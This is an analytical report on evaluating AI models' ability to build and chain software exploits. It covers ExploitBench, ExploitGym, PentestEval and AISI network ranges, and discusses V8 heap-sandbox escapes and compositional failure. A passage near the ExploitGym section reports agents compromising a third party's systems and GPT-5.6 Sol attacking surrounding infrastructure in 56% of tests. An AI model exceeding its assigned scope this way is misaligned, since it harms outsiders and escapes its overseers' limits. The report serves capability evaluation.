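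Dullien shows that small details matter with the example of a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets and should release a secret only to someone who sends the matching password. He wrote two versions that behave identically in normal use, and let an attacker flip one chosen bit in memory. The attacker can use that bit to steal a secret from the version that stores its data as a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next, but he proves that it gives the attacker no meaningful advantage against the version that uses a plain array.

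The paper has implications for exploit chains, though it does not discuss them. An exploit is written for one weird machine in a particular starting state. If an earlier stage leaves the process in a different state, the same inputs may do something else. A developer who joins two stages may therefore have to work out again what the second stage's inputs do, even though that stage worked in its own test.

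This framework also covers process continuation. The weird machine stops when the computer returns to a valid state, and the original program then resumes. To keep a renderer alive after an exploit, the attacker has to return it to a valid state, or close enough that the remaining damage won't crash it during the browser's normal work. An exploit can achieve its goal without doing this, so a stage test that ends when the goal is reached would not check for it.

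Other parts of Dullien's account suggest that joining stages may be easier than this. He thinks attackers like to control which instructions the processor runs because they can then program the processor itself, which is clearly documented, instead of the weird machine. Once an attacker can run native code in the renderer, most of the code that collects information and starts the next stage can be ordinary software. He also notes that an attacker who works on the same target repeatedly can find a technique once and reuse it. The difficult joins are therefore probably between stages that both run inside a corrupted program, such as a V8 bug and an escape from the V8 heap sandbox, or where the next exploit depends on memory that the last one disturbed.

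### From single steps to long tasks in language models

Researchers have also found that language models can fail to combine things they can do separately. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family questions that required two facts, the first of which led to the second. The models consistently failed to combine the facts even when they could answer each part alone, which Press and colleagues called a compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) recounts this result and reports the same gap in newer models on a larger set of tasks, including going from a book to its author's year of birth.

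The paper defines the gap as the share of examples where a model gets both steps right but the combination wrong. This definition is useful for exploit chains because it compares the parts and the whole on the same example. The equivalent would be the share of targets on which every stage works but the chain fails, which cannot be calculated from average scores for each stage.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) treated composition as a limit of the transformer, the architecture behind these models. These early results are now a poor guide to what leading models can do, because the newest models tested in later experiments could carry out far longer sequences of steps by reasoning at length before answering.

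Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran some of those experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They wanted to measure whether a model can carry out a long plan correctly, without also testing whether it can make the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

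All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns, so its accuracy per turn must have dropped along the way.

Part of the reason was that the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on turn 100 fell as the number of errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant. In another experiment, which tested the operations separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. They got worse over time when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they had to look up the numbers as well.

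Building an exploit chain involves a lot of this record-keeping, because the developer has to know which leaked addresses are still valid, which objects are damaged and which process is still running. In that respect, the experiment supports the idea that joining the stages is harder than completing each one separately.

But such a weakness can disappear quickly. In the same paper, versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering were unaffected by planted errors. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, completed no more than six. GPT-5, which reasons first, completed 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. The task was artificial and had only one correct plan, so success at it doesn't prove that a model can handle long practical work.

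The paper also explains why progress on chains could look sudden. If a model gets each step right with probability p, never recovers from an error and stays equally accurate throughout, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises the number of steps it can complete half the time from about 69 to about 693. An exploit chain has few stages, but each takes many steps to build, so a model may never complete a chain while a slightly more accurate successor often does.

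AI agents still had trouble with long sequences of steps in 2026. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, concluded that agents that are good at the parts of a task do not reliably succeed at the whole. For example, accuracy on single calls to a software tool did not predict success on tasks where each call changed the conditions for the next. The review presents this as a possible property of current agents and acknowledges that they have made real progress.

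### Does failure become more likely as a task goes on?

If joining is a separate skill, models should fail at it more often than the length of the task alone would predict. Testing this requires a baseline for how failure grows with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple one using METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.

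Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a task consisted of many small parts and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. A constant failure rate would give it an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, and METR measured 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, though he warned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of task.

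Under this model, it makes no difference where one stage ends and the next begins. For example, a person might need 40 hours to build the stages of a chain and 20 more to join them. An agent with a 40-hour half-life would build all the stages half the time and complete the chain about 35% of the time. If an agent built the stages that often but completed the chain much less often than 35% of the time, it would have a particular problem with joining.

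Later work has made the baseline less certain. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a model in which the failure rate can change during a task. He found that the rate fell for every AI model and fell faster for people, who rarely failed after the first few minutes. His model fitted about as well as METR's own curve, and he cautioned that the data were limited.

Ord accepted the result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026). If hazard rates do decline this way, an agent that has got through the early stages of a chain is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first hour.

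Zhao disputes that conclusion. METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, so it can't show what happens within one task. Some tasks are much harder than others, and agents that get far into a long task are more often working on an easy one. The failure rate would then appear to fall even if it was constant or rising within every task. The mixture of easy and hard targets described above has the same effect.

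Repeated runs of the same task give more information because they show how often an agent succeeds twice. Zhao found no evidence in these runs that failure rates fall within tasks, and the results for the five leading models in METR's older release suggested that the rates rise. In the newer release, the finding for leading models disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

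These results rest on assumptions that no one can verify from the data. One assumption, that a short task is like the beginning of a longer one, is doubtful for an exploit chain, because attacking a kernel is different work from attacking a JavaScript engine. Evaluators do not yet have a reliable general curve for predicting success on a chain from its length.

### Is joining stages just software engineering?

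A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that joining exploits is a separate skill. Much of the work is writing code that connects components, reading crash reports, handling different versions and testing until the result is stable. Software developers do this every day, and AI models have improved quickly at it. METR found that the length of tasks agents could complete was doubling every seven months, on a set that included much software engineering.

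The conditions in which people build exploits support this argument. The finished chain may get only one attempt against a victim, but its developer can run it thousands of times in a laboratory with a debugger attached, and can treat missing primitives and disturbed memory as bugs to fix. Dullien's point about native code also supports it, since much of the connecting code runs on a processor whose behaviour is well documented.

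Ordinary software components usually have designed interfaces and often report errors, whereas a corrupted process may keep running and then crash somewhere unrelated to the cause. The browser's developers also added defences meant to make such behaviour harder to control. The interviews with kernel experts showed that experience with exploits does not guarantee good judgement about reliability. So general programming ability probably accounts for much of the work of joining stages, but it is less clear that it is enough for joins that depend on corrupted memory.

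A supplied-stages test, in which a model receives working exploits for every stage and only has to join them, would help settle whether joining is a distinct skill. If models that can build the stages nearly always join them, a separate skill would explain little. If they often fail, the next step is to compare many models. Failures that become rarer in line with ordinary programming ability would support the sceptical view that joining is part of that ability, even if it remained the hardest part of the work. A model that programs well and builds good stages but repeatedly fails to join them would be evidence for a distinct skill.

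A test that gives a model the stages and asks it to join them would need to use stages that a competent person had already joined. Otherwise, the model might fail because the chain was impossible. The test should also include ordinary software tasks that take people about as long as joining the stages, to separate difficulty with exploits from difficulty with long tasks in general.

Benchmark designers have built some of the tools for such a comparison. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled steps by combining more parts, so researchers can see where agents begin to fail. It also distinguishes tasks that need many actions from short tasks on which an agent wastes many actions. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, created 1,050 business tasks in which later activities depend on earlier ones, and scored both the parts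 and the whole. Scoring exploit chains this way would show whether a chain failed because a stage was missing or because working stages didn't fit together.

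## Benchmarks that grade the steps of a single exploit

In May 2026, two research groups each published a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. ExploitBench scores both the intermediate steps and the finished exploit for each bug. ExploitGym scores only the end result, but it covers ordinary programs and the Linux kernel as well as V8.

### How ExploitBench checks each step

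*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives AI agents 41 known vulnerabilities in V8. For each bug, the agent gets a short description, the patch that fixed it, V8's source code, and tools for building and debugging the engine, but no working exploit. V8's standard defences, including the heap sandbox, are switched on. The agent has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool, and every model tries every bug three times. The benchmark limits turns instead of time or money because AI providers differ so much in speed and price.

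An agent can earn up to 16 flags, each for demonstrating one ability. The flags are grouped into five tiers, numbered from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Ordinary programs check the results, with no human or language model as judge.

At the lowest level, the oracle checks whether the agent's script makes V8 run the patched code. It checks whether the script triggers the bug by running it in both the vulnerable and the repaired engine and comparing the results. It tests a memory-reading primitive by putting a random value in memory and checking whether the exploit can return it. The exploit must show control over execution by sending the processor to an address that changes with every launch. The last flag, for code execution, requires the exploit to perform an action that JavaScript cannot, using a random value supplied for that launch.

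The randomness matters because agents often wrote a leaked or guessed memory address into their scripts. Lee and Brumley found 429 such scripts in an audit of 615 runs. None earned credit, because the addresses had changed by the next launch.

### Results by tier

The table shows results for four of the nine models. A bug counts for a tier if any of the three runs earned at least one of that tier's flags.

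| Tier | What the agent demonstrates | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reaching the patched code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | Triggering the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| 3 | A primitive inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | A leak, read or write outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Control over execution | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

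Anthropic had not released its Mythos Preview model to the public. The other eight models were publicly available, and three of them never built a primitive. The public models did best on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that web pages can run alongside JavaScript. Mythos Preview's 18 successes were more varied: six WebAssembly bugs, three involving V8's compilers or related parts of the engine, and nine from an older set.

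Accounts conflict on how independent these results are. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for its models and was not involved in the measurements. In an Anthropic post, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the company ran all the Claude models itself and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

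Accounts of GPT-5.5's results also differ. In a post for Bugcrowd, the security company where he also works, Brumley wrote that GPT-5.5 got past the heap sandbox on around 50% of the vulnerabilities and achieved code execution on two. The paper's table shows that it got past the sandbox on 2 of 41 vulnerabilities, or 5%. The higher figure may refer to primitives inside the sandbox, which GPT-5.5 built on about half the bugs when it had extra help.

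### Step-to-step rates

The next table divides each count by the count for the tier below to show how often a model got one step further. It covers Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 under the set-ups that Lee and Brumley tried. In the coached runs, the test program reminded the model to submit its work, to consolidate after it had used three quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stopped early. Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding tool.

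| Step | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, coached | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, coached | GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From reaching the code to triggering the bug | 37/41 (90%) | 38/41 (93%) | 27/41 (66%) | 32/41 (78%) | 31/41 (76%) |
| From triggering the bug to a primitive | 35/37 (95%) | 37/38 (97%) | 13/27 (48%) | 22/32 (69%) | 20/31 (65%) |
| From inside the heap sandbox to outside | 21/35 (60%) | 27/37 (73%) | 2/13 (15%) | 1/22 (5%) | 1/20 (5%) |
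| From outside the sandbox to code execution | 18/21 (86%) | 16/27 (59%) | 0/2 (0%) | 0/1 (0%) | 1/1 (100%) |

These rates are upper limits, because a bug can count for one tier without counting for the tier below. Compiler bugs, for instance, rarely cause a crash even when an attacker can use them. Multiplying the rates in the first column gives 18/41, Mythos Preview's overall rate, because the intermediate counts cancel out. This would happen with any counts, so it isn't evidence for the product rule.

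Mythos Preview failed on more bugs at the heap sandbox than at any other stage. Lee and Brumley put its chance of escaping the sandbox, once it had built a primitive inside, at "essentially 1", but they calculated this only for the 21 bugs on which it did escape. Including the 14 bugs on which it built a primitive but did not escape, the rate is at most 21 of 35. The rate is lower still when counted by run, as 99 runs built a primitive inside the sandbox and 41 escaped.

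Extra help improved GPT-5.5's results a lot before the sandbox escape, but not at the escape itself. It obtained a primitive on 13 bugs without help, 22 with coaching and 20 with Codex CLI, but it escaped the sandbox on no more than one bug with either kind of help. Reminders and better record-keeping apparently weren't what it lacked at that stage, although the numbers are small.

With coaching, Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on six more bugs but achieved code execution on two fewer. Perhaps the reminder to consolidate made it settle for easier flags. Its success rate on the last step fell from 86% to 59% even though the model and the bugs were the same, so these rates partly depend on how the researchers prompted it. Cheng and colleagues report that it achieved code execution on 21 bugs across the two set-ups combined, so three tries per bug had not shown everything it could do.

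More turns might also have helped. Lee and Brumley think the public models stopped because of limits in their reasoning, since failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. That seems reasonable for models that hardly ever escaped the sandbox, but less convincing for Mythos Preview. Its successful runs first escaped at turn 206 on average, with a standard deviation of 67, so a somewhat slower run would have reached the 300-turn limit before escaping.

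### Separate scripts and repeated launches

An agent in ExploitBench can submit any number of scripts, and it keeps every flag it earns even if its later scripts can't repeat what earned it. Lee and Brumley wanted agents to be able to develop primitives separately before combining them. They instruct the agent to concentrate on the next flag and not to preserve earlier abilities in each new script.

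Each script starts in a fresh copy of the engine, so an agent can't skip the early steps. A script that writes to memory outside the heap sandbox has to trigger the bug and get past the sandbox again. But the agent could still leak an address with one script and take control of execution with another, even if the two techniques disturb memory in ways that would stop them from working in the same launch. A total of 15 flags may therefore come from one nearly finished exploit or from several separate pieces.

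To earn the code-execution flag, a single script must both corrupt memory in V8 and escape the heap sandbox, so the flag is a small whole-chain test with two stages. Joining them should be difficult because both run inside a corrupted program, but Mythos Preview did it on 18 bugs. This is better evidence of integration than any number of lower flags, though the benchmark does not measure how much effort the joining took.

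The oracle also tests reliability by running each script three times, with memory arranged differently each time, and gives a flag only if all three runs succeed. An exploit that works 70% of the time would pass this test about 34% of the time (0.7³), assuming the runs are independent.

Because agents can resubmit and keep credit for any pass, the rule is weaker than it looks. The same 70% exploit would have an 88% chance of passing at least once in five submissions, and one that works only half the time would have a 74% chance in ten. The rule filters out scripts that depend on a fixed address or a single lucky launch, but a code-execution flag does not prove that an exploit is highly reliable.

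In at least one case, Mythos Preview did much better than the rule requires. The publicly known exploits for a 2023 V8 bug depended on chance, but the model wrote one that was nearly deterministic. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he and the original exploit's author had discussed the same plan but quickly dismissed it as too complex. The model found a reliable method that specialists had rejected, which is notable given how often Zeng and colleagues' experts misjudged reliability. However, this is one selected example, and it concerns reliability within V8.

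### A run that earned every flag but one

GPT-5.5 came closest to a complete exploit on one WebAssembly bug. In one of its three standard runs, it earned 15 flags, including those for reading and writing memory outside the sandbox and for controlling execution, and missed only the flag for code execution. With Codex CLI, it earned that flag on the same bug at turn 165, for $17.80. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on this bug in all three of its standard runs.

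At first this looks like an integration failure, since the model had nearly all the parts but couldn't make a working exploit from them. The scoring rules are consistent with this, because the 15 flags could have come from several scripts, while the final flag requires a leaked address, a way to write memory and control over execution in the same launch.

But code execution also requires a new skill. To earn the flag for control, the exploit only has to send the processor to a chosen address, where it stops. To run code, the attacker must have usable instructions waiting there, or string together pieces of the program's existing code, and then complete an action without crashing first. An agent could combine every other ability in one script and still not know how to do this. If that happened to GPT-5.5, it failed at one more hard step and had no particular problem with joining the stages.

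GPT-5.5 tried this bug nine times, three in each set-up, and achieved code execution once, with Codex CLI. That tool manages the model's context and might help it keep track of the parts, but one success isn't enough to show that it did. If the set-up made no difference, there would still be a one-in-three chance of the success occurring in the Codex CLI runs.

Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts for all the public models, so another researcher could get a better answer by checking how many scripts earned the 15 flags in this run and what the agent was attempting when it stopped. If a single script earned them all, the missing step would be the more likely explanation, whereas several scripts that each worked but crashed when combined would suggest that integration was the problem.

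### Where ExploitBench stops

The agents attack V8 in a standalone program, outside the browser. Code execution there corresponds to running native code in a renderer, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking control of a whole browser tab. In Chrome, the process sandbox would still confine the attacker. An ExploitBench success therefore stops before the next stage of a browser chain, and the exploit never has to pass anything to another process.

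It also isn't clear whether an exploit earns the flag if it performs its action and then crashes, because Lee and Brumley describe the code-execution check in two ways. In one account, the engine looks for the exploit's random value as it shuts down, and in the other, the check uses the same mechanism that catches crashes. Either way, nobody continues browsing in the damaged process, so the benchmark barely tests whether an exploit can keep the process running or clean up after itself.

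Lee and Brumley also chose not to grade weaponization, which means replacing the test action with a useful payload, avoiding detection and staying on the machine afterwards. They didn't grade reliability when the attacker doesn't know the exact build or when memory is in a different state than in the test environment. They warn against reading the scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

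### ExploitGym and the effect of defences

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests many more bugs with a simpler score. Its 898 vulnerabilities come from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. It gets one two-hour attempt and uses the coding tool that the model's developer recommends.

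The target holds a randomly generated secret, which Wang and colleagues also call a flag. An agent should be able to read it only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. To succeed, the agent must submit the flag, and a second AI agent must confirm that the exploit used the intended bug.

In the main experiment, the researchers switched off defences such as address randomisation and the V8 heap sandbox. They then switched these defences back on and reran the tasks each model had solved. The table shows the two best systems.

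| Target | Bugs | Mythos Preview, defences off | Still solved with defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 25 | 71 (14%) | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 17 | 27 (15%) | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 3 | 22 (11%) | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 (17%) | 45 | 120 (13%) | 21 |

Mythos Preview did better on V8, while GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel tasks, so a ranking based on one stage would be a poor guide to the other. A browser chain that ends in the kernel requires both abilities. The two models still tended to solve the same tasks. Both succeeded on 91 of them, when about 21 would be expected if their results were unrelated, which suggests that some bugs are much easier to exploit than others.

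Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder to exploit than ordinary programs. That holds for most of the weaker models, but the two best models had about the same success rate on both when the defences were off.

Defences then removed most of the successes. The reruns probably exaggerate the defences' effect somewhat, because they included only tasks that the model had already solved, and it might have failed some of those on a second try even with the defences still off. The researchers don't report a second round without defences for comparison.

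The V8 results are consistent with those from ExploitBench. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 successes, or 45%, once it had to get past the heap sandbox and randomised addresses. In ExploitBench, it built primitives inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and went on to code execution on 18, or 51%. The benchmarks used different time limits and different sets of bugs, but on both, Mythos Preview lost about half of its V8 exploits between the first boundary and the second, while GPT-5.5 lost nearly all of its exploits.

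In one example from the paper, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, received a five-line script that caused a failure only in a special debugging version of V8. It identified the underlying bug, found a way to read memory out of bounds, extended that access to the whole process and finally ran its own code. Each step depended on the one before. When the researchers switched the defences back on, the exploit failed and the agent could not produce one that worked, so its ability to complete a long series of steps was not enough to cross the second boundary.

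Some of the failures in ExploitGym come from the limits of the test. The researchers do not have a working exploit for every bug, and some bugs may be impossible to exploit. Two hours was also too short to show everything Mythos Preview could do. When given six hours, it was still solving new tasks at the end, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped solving new ones after 30 minutes.

### Captured flags and intended bugs

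Models often got the secret by exploiting a different bug from the one they had been given.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended bug | Through another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |

In most of these cases, the agent came across a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, it decided the assigned bug was unusable and looked for another, sometimes by feeding the program large numbers of unusual inputs.

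Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the intended bug as successes, so that they can compare models on the same problem. That makes sense for judging how serious a particular bug is. For building a chain, the total number of flags may be more useful, since an attacker does not care which bug works, and swapping one bug for another is part of making stages fit together. By that measure the two leading models are much closer, with 226 flags against 210.

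The judging agents decide whether an exploit used the intended bug, and they seem accurate. Human experts labelled 58 runs, and one judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. In both disagreements, the second judge accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug. Only that judge graded Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview's 157 may be slightly too high.

Agents can also look for a flag outside the target, so a captured flag is hard to interpret unless someone checks how the agent got it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of the assigned program. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra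 never did.

### Scores since May 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for newer models on both benchmarks. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also gives results for a new set of V8 bugs.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | V8 bugs from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
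| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the percentage on the public ExploitBench leaderboard is the average share of flags that a model earns per run. If OpenAI uses the same measure, a model that earned every flag up to the edge of the heap sandbox and none beyond it would score 56% (9 of 16 flags). We therefore can't tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% how often it achieved code execution. Astra, by contrast, could score 100% only by achieving code execution on all 41 bugs.

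Four months earlier, the best model had done this on 18 bugs in the standard set-up. ExploitBench can no longer distinguish between models at Astra's level. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the same problem with older tests, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored so close to the maximum that the gap between them was hard to see until ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out.

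The results for Claude Opus 5 bear on whether exploit development is mostly general programming ability. Anthropic says it did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks and attributes its skill to general improvements, yet the model scored 70% on ExploitBench. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that it came close to Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable cyber model, on both benchmarks, doing well with a two-hour limit but falling behind with a six-hour one. SecurityWeek reported that in a separate Anthropic test, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind it at turning them into working exploits. General ability evidently accounts for much of the skill, but something more seems to help with the longer and later parts of the work.

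Astra's perfect score may also reflect knowledge from training rather than skill, since the 41 bugs and exploits for some of them were public. To address this concern, OpenAI assembled 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's rate of code execution on these was 39.0%. This must be an average over repeated runs, since 39.0% of 20 is not a whole number.

The fall from 100% to 39.0% is large, but contamination may not explain all of it. Google keeps strengthening V8, so recent bugs may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI chose the new bugs itself. The gap between the two OpenAI models is far wider on the new bugs, where Astra succeeded about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

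Besides the bugs it had been given, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during this test and used them in an exploit chain.

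## Tests that compare step scores with whole attacks

No public test scores both the separate stages of a browser chain and the whole chain. The closest experiments involve attacks on websites and company networks. Their results only partly apply to browser chains, because what one step passes to the next is different.

### Correcting an attack one step at a time

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides such tests into six stages, which are kinds of work rather than boundaries to cross. A fixed set of tools first collects information about a website. An AI model then lists possible weaknesses, removes those that don't apply, chooses which to attack next, writes an exploit and revises it if it fails. The benchmark has 346 tasks on 12 vulnerable websites, with correct answers from security experts.

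Nine older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, took a separate test for each stage that needs a model. Each test started from the experts' answer to the previous stage.

| Stage | What the score measures | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Removing those that don't apply | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 | 0.65 |
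| Choosing what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Writing the exploit | Share that had the intended effect | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Revising the exploit | Share of broken exploits that ran afterwards | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The researchers then ran whole attacks, using GPT-4o throughout, with three runs on each website. PentestGPT, an assistant that suggests what to do next, succeeded in 39% of runs when human experts carried out its suggestions and in 31% when another AI agent did, a difference of only three runs in 36. Of two fully autonomous agents, PentestAgent succeeded in 3% of runs and VulnBot in 6%. A simple pipeline that ran the stages in order, passing each result to the next, matched PentestGPT with the AI agent at 31%.

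Multiplying GPT-4o's first four scores gives about 2%, far below the 31% that the pipeline achieved. Multiplication doesn't work here because most of the scores aren't success rates. One usable weakness may be enough to break in, so an attacker doesn't need to find every weakness on the experts' list. The pipeline could also revise an exploit that failed. Step scores can be multiplied only if each one is the probability of getting through that step.

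Yang and colleagues replaced the pipeline's own results with the experts' answers, one more stage each time. A correct list of weaknesses raised the success rate from 31% to 50%. Adding correct filtering raised it to 53%, and adding correct choices about what to attack next raised it to 67%. In the remaining third of runs, GPT-4o was given the correct targets but couldn't produce a working exploit.

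The paper calls the choice of what to attack next a major bottleneck, although the list of weaknesses made a bigger difference (19 points against 14). Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that, with all three corrections, the pipeline solved seven websites in every run and the other five in at least one run. That makes at least 26 successes in 36 runs, or 72%, but the paper gives 67%. The corrections still helped, but their exact effect is uncertain.

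This experiment measures how much early mistakes harm later stages, which testing each stage separately cannot show. It measures integration less well, because the experts' answers already fitted together.

One website did show a clear failure to carry a result from one stage to the next. Every system tested there exploited the same flaw and received a piece of the site's source code, which revealed a hidden page that would run an attacker's commands. The simple pipeline added the page to its list of weaknesses. PentestGPT tried known flaws in the site's software first and noticed the page only after those attempts failed, while PentestAgent never noticed it.

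The models also tended to judge each vulnerability alone. In one case, GPT-4o overlooked that it had to log in before it could use a more powerful vulnerability. When the researchers told the models what each step of the attack was for, their average score for choosing the next attack doubled to 0.50. Asking them to reason step by step raised the average only to 0.31, but the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 0.32 to 0.55. Newer models, which reason at length by default, are probably less prone to judging vulnerabilities in isolation.

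### Average steps and finished runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten runs.

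An average step count doesn't show where individual runs stop. In a 32-step attack, ten runs that all stop after step 16 have the same average as five that finish and five that complete no steps. A model with the first set of results would be stuck at one obstacle, while a model with the second could already take over the network half the time.

Mythos Preview's average is misleading for this reason. Three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for the seven runs that failed. Those seven got barely further than Opus 4.6 did, so most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three finished runs.

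The average number of steps completed can also be compared with the number of finished runs. If every step has the same probability p of success, as in Sinha and colleagues' calculation, a model that stops at its first failure completes p + p² + … + p³² steps on average and finishes the 32-step attack with probability p³². If the average is 16 steps, p is about 95%, so the model should finish about two runs in ten.

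The table applies this to AISI's results and to later results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with AISI.

| Model | Average steps | Runs finished | Expected if every step were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 2–3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 4–5 of 10 |
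| Leading US models, summer 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 8 of 10 |

In every row, the models finished fewer runs than expected, though each row covers only ten runs, so no single row is strong evidence. Later steps may be harder, or long attacks may become difficult to keep track of. The limit of 100 million tokens per run could also explain the shortfall, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

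AISI's chart marks nine milestones, from reconnaissance to full takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The milestones show roughly where a model slows down. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that such charts can't show whether a model lacks a skill needed at one step or fails to plan and act over a long attack.

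Reading the runs can show where a model got stuck. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure doesn't show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

### Single skills and long attacks

Models that had nearly mastered AISI's separate tasks still failed many complete attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack The Last Ones in six of ten runs and another, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single-skill tasks every time, and each of those would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth whenever AISI removed the token limit, but completed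 The Last Ones in only three of ten runs. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures, although a 20-hour attack is still much longer than an eight-hour task.

Single-skill scores and complete attacks also ranked two models differently in AISI's first tests of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But GPT-5.5 finished the network attack twice in ten runs, while Mythos Preview finished it three times. Both gaps are too small to establish which model is better at expert tasks or at complete attacks.

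*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a larger contrast. Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare two of OpenAI's models on single-skill tasks and on ten long scenarios that required planning and recovery from setbacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
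| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

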